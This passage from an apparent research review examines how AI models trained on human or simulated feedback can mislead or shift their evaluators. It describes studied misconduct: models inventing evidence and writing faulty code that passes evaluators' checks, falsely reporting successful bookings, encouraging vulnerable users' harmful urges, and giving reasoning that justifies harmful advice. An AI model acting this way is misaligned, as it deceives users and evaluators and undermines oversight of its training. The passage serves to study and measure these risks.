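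Better AI is a plausible cause, but the data cannot establish it. The average strength of the models rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that changed steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. The site also has no record of how much AI its visitors used elsewhere. It is also unclear whether people demanded more from an answer or merely became better at noticing its flaws.

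### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Zhang and colleagues studied expert judges over a shorter period. They recruited 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, every researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea on nine scales, giving 7,938 ratings across both rounds. The human-written idea came from a recent paper close to the researcher's field. Each researcher saw the same one in both rounds, without knowing beforehand that it would be repeated.

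The average overall rating of this repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of ten, but the 95 percent interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have changed. Individual ratings were much less stable, with a reliability of 0.586, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two rounds. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded ordinary rating error. The importance people attached to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. If their standards changed, they became more lenient overall, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters became stricter.

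The AI system had generated 100 ideas for each researcher, and an automated evaluator chose which six to show. Between the rounds, the team tuned this evaluator to match the first set of human ratings. The ideas it then selected scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first round. To correct for any drift in the judges' standards, the team subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. After this correction, the change was −0.156 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

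Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning to one set of ratings brought only a transient gain. Their evidence does not fully support this, because the interval after correction still includes the entire original gain. The correction relies on one repeated idea per person, so it adds the error from both ratings of that idea to the result. A safer conclusion is that they could not tell whether the ideas were better or the judges were more lenient.

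Ratings of the AI-generated ideas suggest that the correction may even have been too large. On average, 2.78 of the six ideas in the second round had already appeared in the first. The ideas that did not repeat scored 0.57 points higher in the second round, about twice the overall gain of 0.29. If the overlap was similar for everyone, ratings of the repeated AI ideas must have stayed roughly level, which would mean that the judges had not become more lenient towards AI ideas. However, the tuned evaluator may have favoured ideas whose first ratings were high by luck. Such ratings tend to fall the second time, which could hide an increase in leniency.

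The study cannot show whether AI caused the drift, whatever its true size, because every participating researcher rated AI ideas in both rounds, so there was no unexposed group. The researchers may have become familiar with the scales or read new work in their field. They may also have come to appreciate the human-written idea more after seeing the AI ones, which received substantially lower ratings. The average rating of the ideas shown just before the human-written one had no significant effect, which is evidence against an immediate contrast but does not rule out a slower one.

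### How many people a test needs

Adding an unexposed group would let researchers attribute a change in ratings to the AI, but the study would have to be much larger. Suppose researchers randomly assign $n$ people to each group, and everyone rates one anchor item before and after the exposure period. If the error in each rating has standard deviation $\sigma$, the change in one person's rating has variance $2\sigma^2$, as in the noise-floor calculation. The difference between the two groups' average changes then has variance $4\sigma^2/n$.

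Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. This requires the effect $\delta$ to be about 2.8 times as large as the standard error. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = 2.8^2 \cdot \frac{4\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Zhang and colleagues found an error of 1.585 points. A shift of 0.3 points would be worth detecting, since it is about the size of the gain they first credited to tuning. With these numbers,

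$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{4 \times 1.585^2}{0.3^2} \approx 875$$

A test would therefore need about 875 people in each group, or 1,750 in all. With 63 people per group, it could reliably detect only shifts of about 1.1 points or more.

The experiment needs fewer people if each person rates more anchor items. With ten items each, about 88 people per group would be enough, provided that the errors on different items are independent and the model shifts all ten equally. The saving would be smaller if some of the 1.585 points reflects genuine changes of mind, because people whose general standards have moved by different amounts will still differ however many items they rate.

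The faces experiment could use only fifty people per group largely because each participant made hundreds of quick judgments. This reduced the standard error of the group's average to 1.1 percentage points, well below the 6.4-point shift. Raters of long chatbot answers cannot judge that quickly, so experiments on them will need many more people or many sessions.

### Changed values or changed ways of answering

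Even a well-measured shift in ratings can be interpreted in more than one way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* shows that people's choices can be changed even when they all learn the same scoring rules. Participants learned a delivery game in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns fifty. They then compared pairs of short routes. A route can be judged by the points it has collected so far or by how far it falls short of the best possible play. The second method can favour a route that has collected fewer points but is heading for the destination.

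One group saw how many points each route collected, a second saw how far each route fell short of the best play, and a third saw neither. The 124 participants were not told to use these numbers, but the first two groups' choices fitted the measure they saw significantly better than the third group's choices did. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also made their choices fit it better, while changing just the wording of the question had a significant effect in only some settings.

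The effect of the teaching did not always carry over to a new task. When people learned a measure in the delivery game and then judged routes in a space game with different scoring, only the simpler measure, points collected, still influenced their choices. The researchers suspect that learning the harder measure and then a second game tired people out.

The participants knew throughout what was worth points, so the experiments changed how they turned their values into choices, not the values themselves. A model that regularly draws attention to certain features of its answers might affect evaluators in the same way, though these experiments did not involve such a model. To distinguish this effect from a change in values, researchers could ask evaluators to judge the anchor items under several wordings or in several settings, since a change in values should show up in all of them.

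Some ratings may not express any settled value. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two public datasets of the kind developers use to train models on human feedback. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for instructions on sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed in little but their wording.

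In one of the datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57 percent of these as non-attitudes, where the person had no real opinion to report, and another 32 percent as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For instance, one annotator rated a neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model first at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages cover only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they do not show what share of all ratings is unreliable. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content could support a real opinion.

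If people have no opinion about a greeting, they have no standard for an AI model to change. Their average rating could still shift, and the shift would count toward performative power, but it would be hard to interpret. Anchor items should therefore be ones that an unexposed group rates consistently. However, opinions that people form on the spot may be the easiest to influence, and a test restricted to settled opinions would miss that influence.

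Inconsistency also affects the average rating. In the dataset on harmfulness, annotators who were more consistent than average rated content about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts, although nobody had changed their mind. A developer that tightened its quality checks between two rounds of rating could therefore see a large shift and attribute it to the model, unless it compared the same people in both rounds.

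## Experiments in which people misjudge a model's own outputs

People can approve of model outputs that don't deserve it without any change in how they judge. Researchers can show this by varying the outputs and checking people's judgments against known answers. These experiments cannot show that a person's judgment has changed, because they don't compare how the same person judges the same item at different times.

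### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic demonstration that models can become misleading without anyone intending it. Earlier researchers had made models misleading by instructing them to deceive or by training them on deliberately flawed rewards. Wen and colleagues trained small language models to maximise a reward that imitated human judgment, then had people judge the outputs.

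In the first task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Readers without a time limit had already established the right answer. The researchers ran this task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, the model wrote short programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test in a benchmark. A pilot study had shown that evaluators typically check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests.

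Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
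|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely moved in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs, though Wen and colleagues do not make this calculation. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, approving one more wrong output adds one approval and one error, while approving one more correct output adds an approval and removes an error. The rise in wrongly approved outputs is therefore half the sum of the increases in approval and error. For programs that is $(14.3 + 14.4)/2 \approx 14.4$ points,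 so practically all the extra approval went to faulty programs. In the first row it is 10.8 points, which means that evaluators approved about eleven more wrong answers in every hundred outputs and about five fewer correct ones.

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that the passage did not contain, and contradicted itself less often in its arguments. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, and the evaluator found it faulty on the first test.

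The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so carelessness does not explain the results. The reward does seem to matter, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people much less.

Each evaluator saw a question only once, because seeing it again might have improved their judgment. This made it impossible to compare any evaluator's standards over time. But the same people judged both models' outputs, so a slow change in their standards would probably have affected both sets of judgments.

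### Whether the training was ordinary

The main dispute is about how the researchers trained the models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each passage to a small fraction of its length before the model saw it. They estimate that this made 86 to 88 percent of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

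Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with whole passages and had a newer model, Llama 3.1, reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

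In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that many developers cut long texts to save computing power. They wrote that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate hurried raters who cannot check a long document. Some raters do work this way, but that does not explain why the model itself should have to answer without the passage. Their published paper presented the training as standard and mentioned neither restriction.

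People did approve more of the trained model's errors, and the critique does not change that result, but it weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the better-trained model's remaining errors would be. They also found cuts that affected roughly a third of the programming problems, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect in that task. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that ordinary training produces misleading outputs, although it comes from only ten evaluators.

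### Evaluators with help

Wen and colleagues' evaluators worked without an AI assistant. Later experiments suggest that an assistant can reduce such errors, but that the kind of help it gives matters a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims with an AI assistant. Showing them only the evidence it had found, along with the search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the assistant's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. No other form of assistance in that experiment achieved both. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports a similar contrast among people who picked the legal provision that online content violated. When the AI was wrong, they did 28 percentage points better with "evaluative" assistance, which generally sets out evidence for and against the options, than with a conventional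 explanation.

People can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They flagged 44 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct assessments. But they revised only 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17 percent they revised where it was right. If developers trained a model on those ratings, the training data would omit most of the experts' doubts.

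These experiments neither confirm nor refute the 2024 result, because they used planted errors or an assistant's ordinary mistakes. Errors that survive training for human approval may be harder to catch.

### Influence that ratings do not reveal

Even if people approve wrong answers, their opinion of the system as a whole might show when it is influencing them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested something close to this with 240 people who had invested in shares before. Participants ranked three comparable pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, without regard to the participant's own. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their job, income and age. Everyone got the same evidence in the same order.

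With these personal arguments, 59.2 percent of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent without them. Their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence, correctness and four other qualities did not detectably change. For six of the seven ratings, the data also ruled out differences larger than 0.4 standard deviations, though Rahman and colleagues chose that threshold after collecting the data. The result for the seventh, likeability, was inconclusive, and the rating fell if anything. Matching the AI's conversational style to a participant's personality did not reliably affect decisions or ratings.

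The experiment gives a lower bound on performative power over decisions. The distance between two rankings is the total number of places the stocks move, which is at most four. People who heard personal arguments ended up 0.5 closer, on average, to the ranking the AI had argued for. Because the researchers assigned people at random, $P$ is at least about 0.5 relative to the version without personal arguments. The average trust ratings alone would have shown almost no effect.

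Flattery from an AI can change both how people judge their own actions and how they rate the AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got affirmation rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again.

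In another experiment, participants read replies to an imagined conflict. All the replies came from an AI, but Cheng and colleagues told half of the participants that a person had written them. Participants rated the replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, yet this belief made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

The experiments had no neutral version for comparison, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people less sure they were right, rather than from flattery making them more sure. A later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), also supports some caution. It compared flattering with neutral AI among 1,099 people and found that, after a single conversation, flattery had not made them blame the other person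 more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from feeling in the right, so this result is compatible with the earlier one.

A model can also receive lower ratings without having less influence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, it was right 81.9 percent of the time, against 59.6 percent for the ordinary version and 8.7 percent for the most flattering one. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users most of the time. The versions did not differ detectably in how often people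 changed their opinions, though with about fifty people per version the study could have missed a moderate difference. The accuracy-first version was more likely than the ordinary one to leave people less confident in their opinions.

| Comparison | Effect on people's own judgments | Ratings of the AI or its replies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal instead of general arguments (Rahman and colleagues) | More changed rankings | No detectable difference |
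| Affirming instead of disapproving replies (Cheng and colleagues) | Surer of being in the right | Higher |
| AI label instead of human label (Cheng and colleagues) | No detectable difference | Lower |
| Accuracy-first instead of ordinary version (Naveed and Fain) | Loss of confidence more likely; no detectable difference in changed opinions | Lower |

The dependable evidence of a system's influence is what people go on to judge or choose. A developer cannot infer that influence from how people rate the system. Asking people whether they felt influenced is somewhat better than relying on ratings, at least in the stock experiment, where the average answer rose from 4.46 to 5.20 out of seven with personal arguments. But people in Glickman and Sharot's experiments underestimated the influence of a biased program, and feeling influenced did not stop the investors from changing their rankings.

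### Misleading a judgment or changing a judge

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved a model's wrong answers, but they might still have judged any other model's answers as before. Whether this counts as power over evaluators depends on what the measure is for.

There is a good case for counting misled judgments in the measure. In training, a mistaken approval rewards the error whether or not the evaluator's standards have changed. The 2022 definition also does not specify how an operator must change people's behaviour, or require the change to last. Leaving out misled judgments would exclude a rise of 24 percentage points, far larger than the shift of 6 to 12 points in the faces experiment, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

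But a broad measure of this kind has to use ratings of the model's own outputs, which also rise when the outputs improve. A model that solved twice as many problems would appear to have gained a lot of power over its judges. To correct for this, an investigator has to subtract the approval the model deserved. That requires knowing the right answers, and developers rely on human ratings largely where they don't know those answers.

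A theoretical objection is also that training that finds errors people already overlook is learning rather than steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense, even though the model is learning people's weaknesses. The cap derived from Proposition 1 limits only gains from steering. $P$ and the cap could therefore both be zero while a model still gained 24 points by fooling judges who had not changed.

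The remedies also differ. More time, better tools or a second opinion can correct the judgment of an evaluator who was misled, but an evaluator whose standards have changed will misjudge the next model too, even after the developer withdraws the model that changed them.

For these reasons it seems better to reserve performative power over evaluators for changes that show up on fixed items after a stated period, and to report undeserved approval as a separate number. The earlier split of a score into better answers and changed judges then needs a third part. Let $S_c$ be the share of outputs that are correct and approved, and $S_w$ the share that are wrong and approved, so that $S = S_c + S_w$. When model $f$ replaces $\phi$,

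$$S(f,f) - S(\phi,\phi) = \big[S_c(\phi,f) - S_c(\phi,\phi)\big] + \big[S_w(\phi,f) - S_w(\phi,\phi)\big] + \big[S(f,f) - S(\phi,f)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change in deserved approval, the second is the change in undeserved approval, and the third is the effect of changes in the judges. In the programming task, the change in deserved approval was about zero and the change in undeserved approval was about 14 points. Nobody measured the effect of changes in the judges.

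Being misled repeatedly might also change how people judge later answers. Someone who accepts invented statistics for weeks, and never learns that they were false, could come to expect statistics in a good answer. The closest evidence comes from a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 1,364 people either talked with an AI about personal matters every other day or were in a control group without one. People felt slightly more understood by the AI as the sessions went on, and the increase was steeper with a flattering AI than with a neutral one. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations, so either the people or the conversations must have changed. People's other ratings of the sessions stayed level or declined a little, so they had not simply become more generous.

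By the end, people with the flattering AI were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), although they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from an AI may raise the standard people apply to each other, which would mean the AI had changed how they judge. But participants rated different interactions, so the interactions themselves may have become worse.

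### Adding anchor items to the 2024 design

A modified version of Wen and colleagues' experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would randomly assign evaluators to three groups, each judging answers to the same 100 questions over a few weeks. The first group would see arguments the model wrote before training, the second would see arguments it wrote after training, and the third would choose between the answers without seeing any arguments. Evaluators would not be told which of their judgments were right, because that would teach them to judge better.

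Everyone would then judge the same 40 anchor items, which are saved answers and arguments from an unrelated model about new passages. Half of the answers would be correct. Some arguments should use the trained model's techniques, such as invented statistics, and others should not, because evaluators' judgment might change for only one kind of argument. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so no evaluator would have to see a question twice.

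If the second group approved more errors during the 100 questions but judged the anchors like the other groups, the model would have misled people on those questions without changing how they judge in any way the anchors could detect. If the group also approved more of the wrong anchors, its standards would have changed. Approving more of the correct anchors too would suggest general leniency, while approving fewer would mean that people had become worse at telling right from wrong. The group might instead approve fewer wrong anchors than the others because it had grown suspicious of smooth arguments. A second set of anchors a month later would show whether any change lasted.

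The test would have to be large. Assume that people approve 45 percent of wrong anchors on average, and that individuals' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 wrong anchors each, one person's observed rate has a variance of $0.45 \times 0.55/20 + 0.10^2 \approx 0.0224$. To detect a difference of five points between two groups with the usual 80 percent chance, each group needs

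$$n = 2.8^2 \cdot \frac{2 \times 0.0224}{0.05^2} \approx 140$$

At three minutes per item, 420 people would each work seven hours, for a total of 2,940 hours, not counting the follow-up. Wen and colleagues' whole human study took 150 hours. An experiment with groups of 35 people, the size of their entire question-answering panel, could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

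The three groups could also judge one saved batch of the trained model's outputs. The difference between the second group's judgments and the first's would estimate the third bracket in the formula. To answer the objection about training, researchers could run the experiment once with the original model and once with a model trained on whole passages.

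## Training experiments that test whether models exploit influence over their raters

Performative power measures how far a model could shift its evaluators, whether or not it ever does. For training to favour models that use this power, shifting the evaluators must raise the models' scores, and the training algorithm must respond to the increase. Whether it responds can depend on seemingly minor details, such as how long a developer waits before comparing two versions.

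### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues defined auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They call an incentive to cause such a shift present if the shift would improve the algorithm's performance. The incentive is revealed if the algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would learn to cause the shift more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. An algorithm pursues the incentive if it actually causes the shift.

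As described earlier, a news site's recommender has an incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict. A recommender that learns only from the latest click gets no information about who comes back, so the incentive stays hidden. Running several recommenders for a month and keeping the most accurate one can reveal the incentive. The recommenders might still not pursue it, because learning which articles drive people away may be too hard.

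A model has no incentive to exploit influence over its evaluators when its performative power over them is zero, but high power doesn't guarantee that incentive. For example, a model that taught its evaluators to notice errors would shift their judgments but might lower its own score.

Hiding an incentive doesn't stop a model from changing people by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding an algorithm for keeping people's preferences fixed, which could also prevent legitimate changes.

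### Two tests for small programs

Krueger and colleagues designed very simple tests in which a program would almost certainly pursue an incentive if its training revealed one. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected error in that round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round.

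Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 from the next round's error. A program that always did this would reduce its expected error by a net 0.75 per round by making a worse prediction. A chatbot would do something similar if it gave answers that evaluators liked slightly less today but that made them easier to please next month.

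The other test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point, so constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5. The researchers set the program to maximise only its current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect, and a program that mostly cooperates fails the test.

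Ordinary training almost always passed both tests, because each update depended only on the current round. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but large populations often failed, especially when replacements were frequent. Although the scoring rule had not changed, a copy that had cooperated in one round began the next with an extra point, which made it more likely to survive and be copied.

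Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, could also fail without a population. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Because programs tend to repeat their moves, cooperation usually followed cooperation and appeared more rewarding than it was. This happened only when the researchers fixed the starting state and gave the program one artificial memory; otherwise, it always learned to defect.

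These programs were tiny, and the tests don't measure how often large models would fail. They do show that adding a second layer of selection can make a safe training method unsafe in this respect. For example, a developer adds such a layer by giving several versions of a chatbot to separate groups of users for a month and keeping the one with the best ratings at the end. By then, each version has had a month to influence the users who rate it.

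### Rotating the raters

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the programs through copies of the environment. A program that gives up reward to improve the next round then leaves the benefit to whichever program takes its place. Rotation brought cooperation close to the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten programs with replacements after every round, where programs still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

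The remedy failed in a more realistic setting, a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article always increased interest in its topic, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them, so every recommender changed its readers to some extent. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster. Above 60 percent accuracy, these recommenders caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without this method.

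Context swapping did not noticeably reduce this change. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the site diverged, so the best recommendation on one could be a poor choice on another.

Developers could rotate human evaluators in the same way. Five groups could rate five models, with each group moving to a new model every week, and the developer could compare the models' ratings after four weeks. No group would rate the same model twice before the comparison, so a model could not benefit from having changed a group. The evaluators would still change, and performative power would stay the same, but selection would no longer favour the models that changed them most. But if the groups developed very different standards, rotation might make the ratings harder to learn from, as it did on the simulated site.

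### Language models and simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn to exploit the people who rate them. Using real users would have been expensive and raised ethical problems, so the researchers had other language models play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

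The conversations came from four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in total.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or drinking | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
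| Politics | A user asks a politically charged question | Agree, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Before training, the model had behaved well in almost all settings, except for some advice conversations, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

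Most real people would not approve of a therapist who encouraged their addiction, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. The model could read a short profile of each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade at even smaller shares.

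In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, the profiles differed only in an irrelevant detail, the user's favourite colour. The model still learned to target the users who liked red, and it did so faster than it had with the descriptions of gullibility. In another version, the openings were identical and only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was vulnerable. The model then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent with the others.

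Williams and colleagues call this behaviour feedback gaming, as distinct from feedback tampering, in which a model changes what people value. The simulated users started each conversation afresh, so the model exploited the way they already rated answers. Its higher ratings were what this report calls undeserved approval, like the approval a trained model gained by misleading human evaluators, and ratings of anchor items would not have changed. The advice setting comes closest to steering, because the model's advice affected what users did next, which in turn affected how they rated the rest of the conversation.

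### When influence falls on a few people

Targeting of this kind exposes a weakness in performative power as a measure. Suppose a model makes 2 percent of evaluators much more likely to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, raising the probability by 0.9, and leaves everyone else unchanged. If no other available model has a larger average effect, then

$$P = 0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.018$$

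The faces experiment gave a lower bound of 0.064, more than three times as high, for a mild bias across a whole group. A model that moved every evaluator by 0.018 would also have the same $P$ as one that completely changed the judgment of a few.

One alternative is to report the largest average shift in any subgroup. If $\mathcal{G}$ is a list of groups, such as age bands or levels of experience, the measure becomes

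$$P_{\mathcal{G}} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{u \in G} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big]$$

This gives 0.9 if the list includes the vulnerable evaluators as a group. But an investigator has to draw up the list, and few would think to divide people by favourite colour. If the list is very long, some small group will always appear by chance to have moved.

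Averaging over the most affected share of people, whoever they are, avoids the need for a list. Let $P_\alpha$ be the largest average shift that any action causes among the share $\alpha$ of people it affects most. Those people cannot contribute more than the whole of the overall average, so

$$P_\alpha \le \frac{P}{\alpha}$$

Even if a developer could establish that $P$ was at most 0.018, it would know only that no available model shifts its most affected 2 percent by more than 0.9, which is almost no reassurance when the quantity being shifted is a probability. To guarantee that the most affected 2 percent move by no more than 0.1, the developer would have to show that $P$ is at most 0.002.

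The measures compare as follows for two models with the same $P$:

| Measure | Everyone moves by 0.018 | 2 percent move by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Average over the most affected 10 percent | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Average over the most affected 2 percent | 0.018 | 0.9 |
| Share of people who move by at least 0.5 | 0 | 2% |

The best choice depends on the purpose. Protecting evaluators from harm requires knowing about the most affected people, while a developer worried about its training data needs to know how much of the feedback those people supply, which can be far more than their share of the population. If every conversation with a vulnerable 2 percent ended up in the best-rated sixteenth, they would make up 32 percent of the good examples. Weighting each person by their share of those examples would raise the average shift from 0.018 to 0.288. Real feedback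 can also be lopsided, because a few enthusiastic users could supply much of a rare signal such as the "Love" reactions on Meta's chatbot.

Measures that focus on the most affected people are also more vulnerable to rating error. The rating error that Zhang and colleagues found gives a noise floor of about 1.8 points on average, but about 6 points for the 2 percent of people whose ratings differ most, if the errors are normally distributed. Selecting the people with the largest changes would therefore mostly select those with the largest rating errors.

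A better method uses half of the anchor items to identify the people who seem to have moved most, and the other half to measure how far they moved. Errors on the first half then do not affect the measurement. The unexposed group should go through the same procedure.

Small panels may not include anyone who is vulnerable. If 2 percent of the population were vulnerable, InstructGPT's 40 contractors would have had a 45 percent chance of including none of them. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a three-point shift on one anchor item takes about nine affected people in each group. Each group would therefore need roughly 450 people, and the investigator would also have to identify the nine.

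Paid raters may be harder to target. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among annotators. But when annotators talk with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, their messages can reveal who they are.

### Remedies that worked in some settings

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety data into the training. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the total. The safety data did improve the model's scores on standard benchmarks, so the model looked safer without behaving much better towards the vulnerable users.

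The benchmarks missed most of the harm because a test cannot detect harmful behaviour without including the cue that triggers it. Training on user feedback often had no effect on scores for sycophancy and toxicity, even when every simulated user was vulnerable. When only 2 percent were vulnerable, the trained therapy model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed everything above 2. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming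 success, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning privately, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A reader who trusted this reasoning could conclude that the model was well meaning but misguided, although training had rewarded the harmful advice.

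### When training favours pleasing the grader

The programs in the 2020 tests exploited the scoring because selection favoured whatever scored well, even though they had no concept of a grader. More capable models can also work out how their outputs are scored and act on that knowledge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their grader is an automated process rather than a person.

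Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If the grader is $G$, the other party is $D$, and $f$ and $\neg f$ are the two styles, the measure is

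$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$. If the first copy used it 90 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap.

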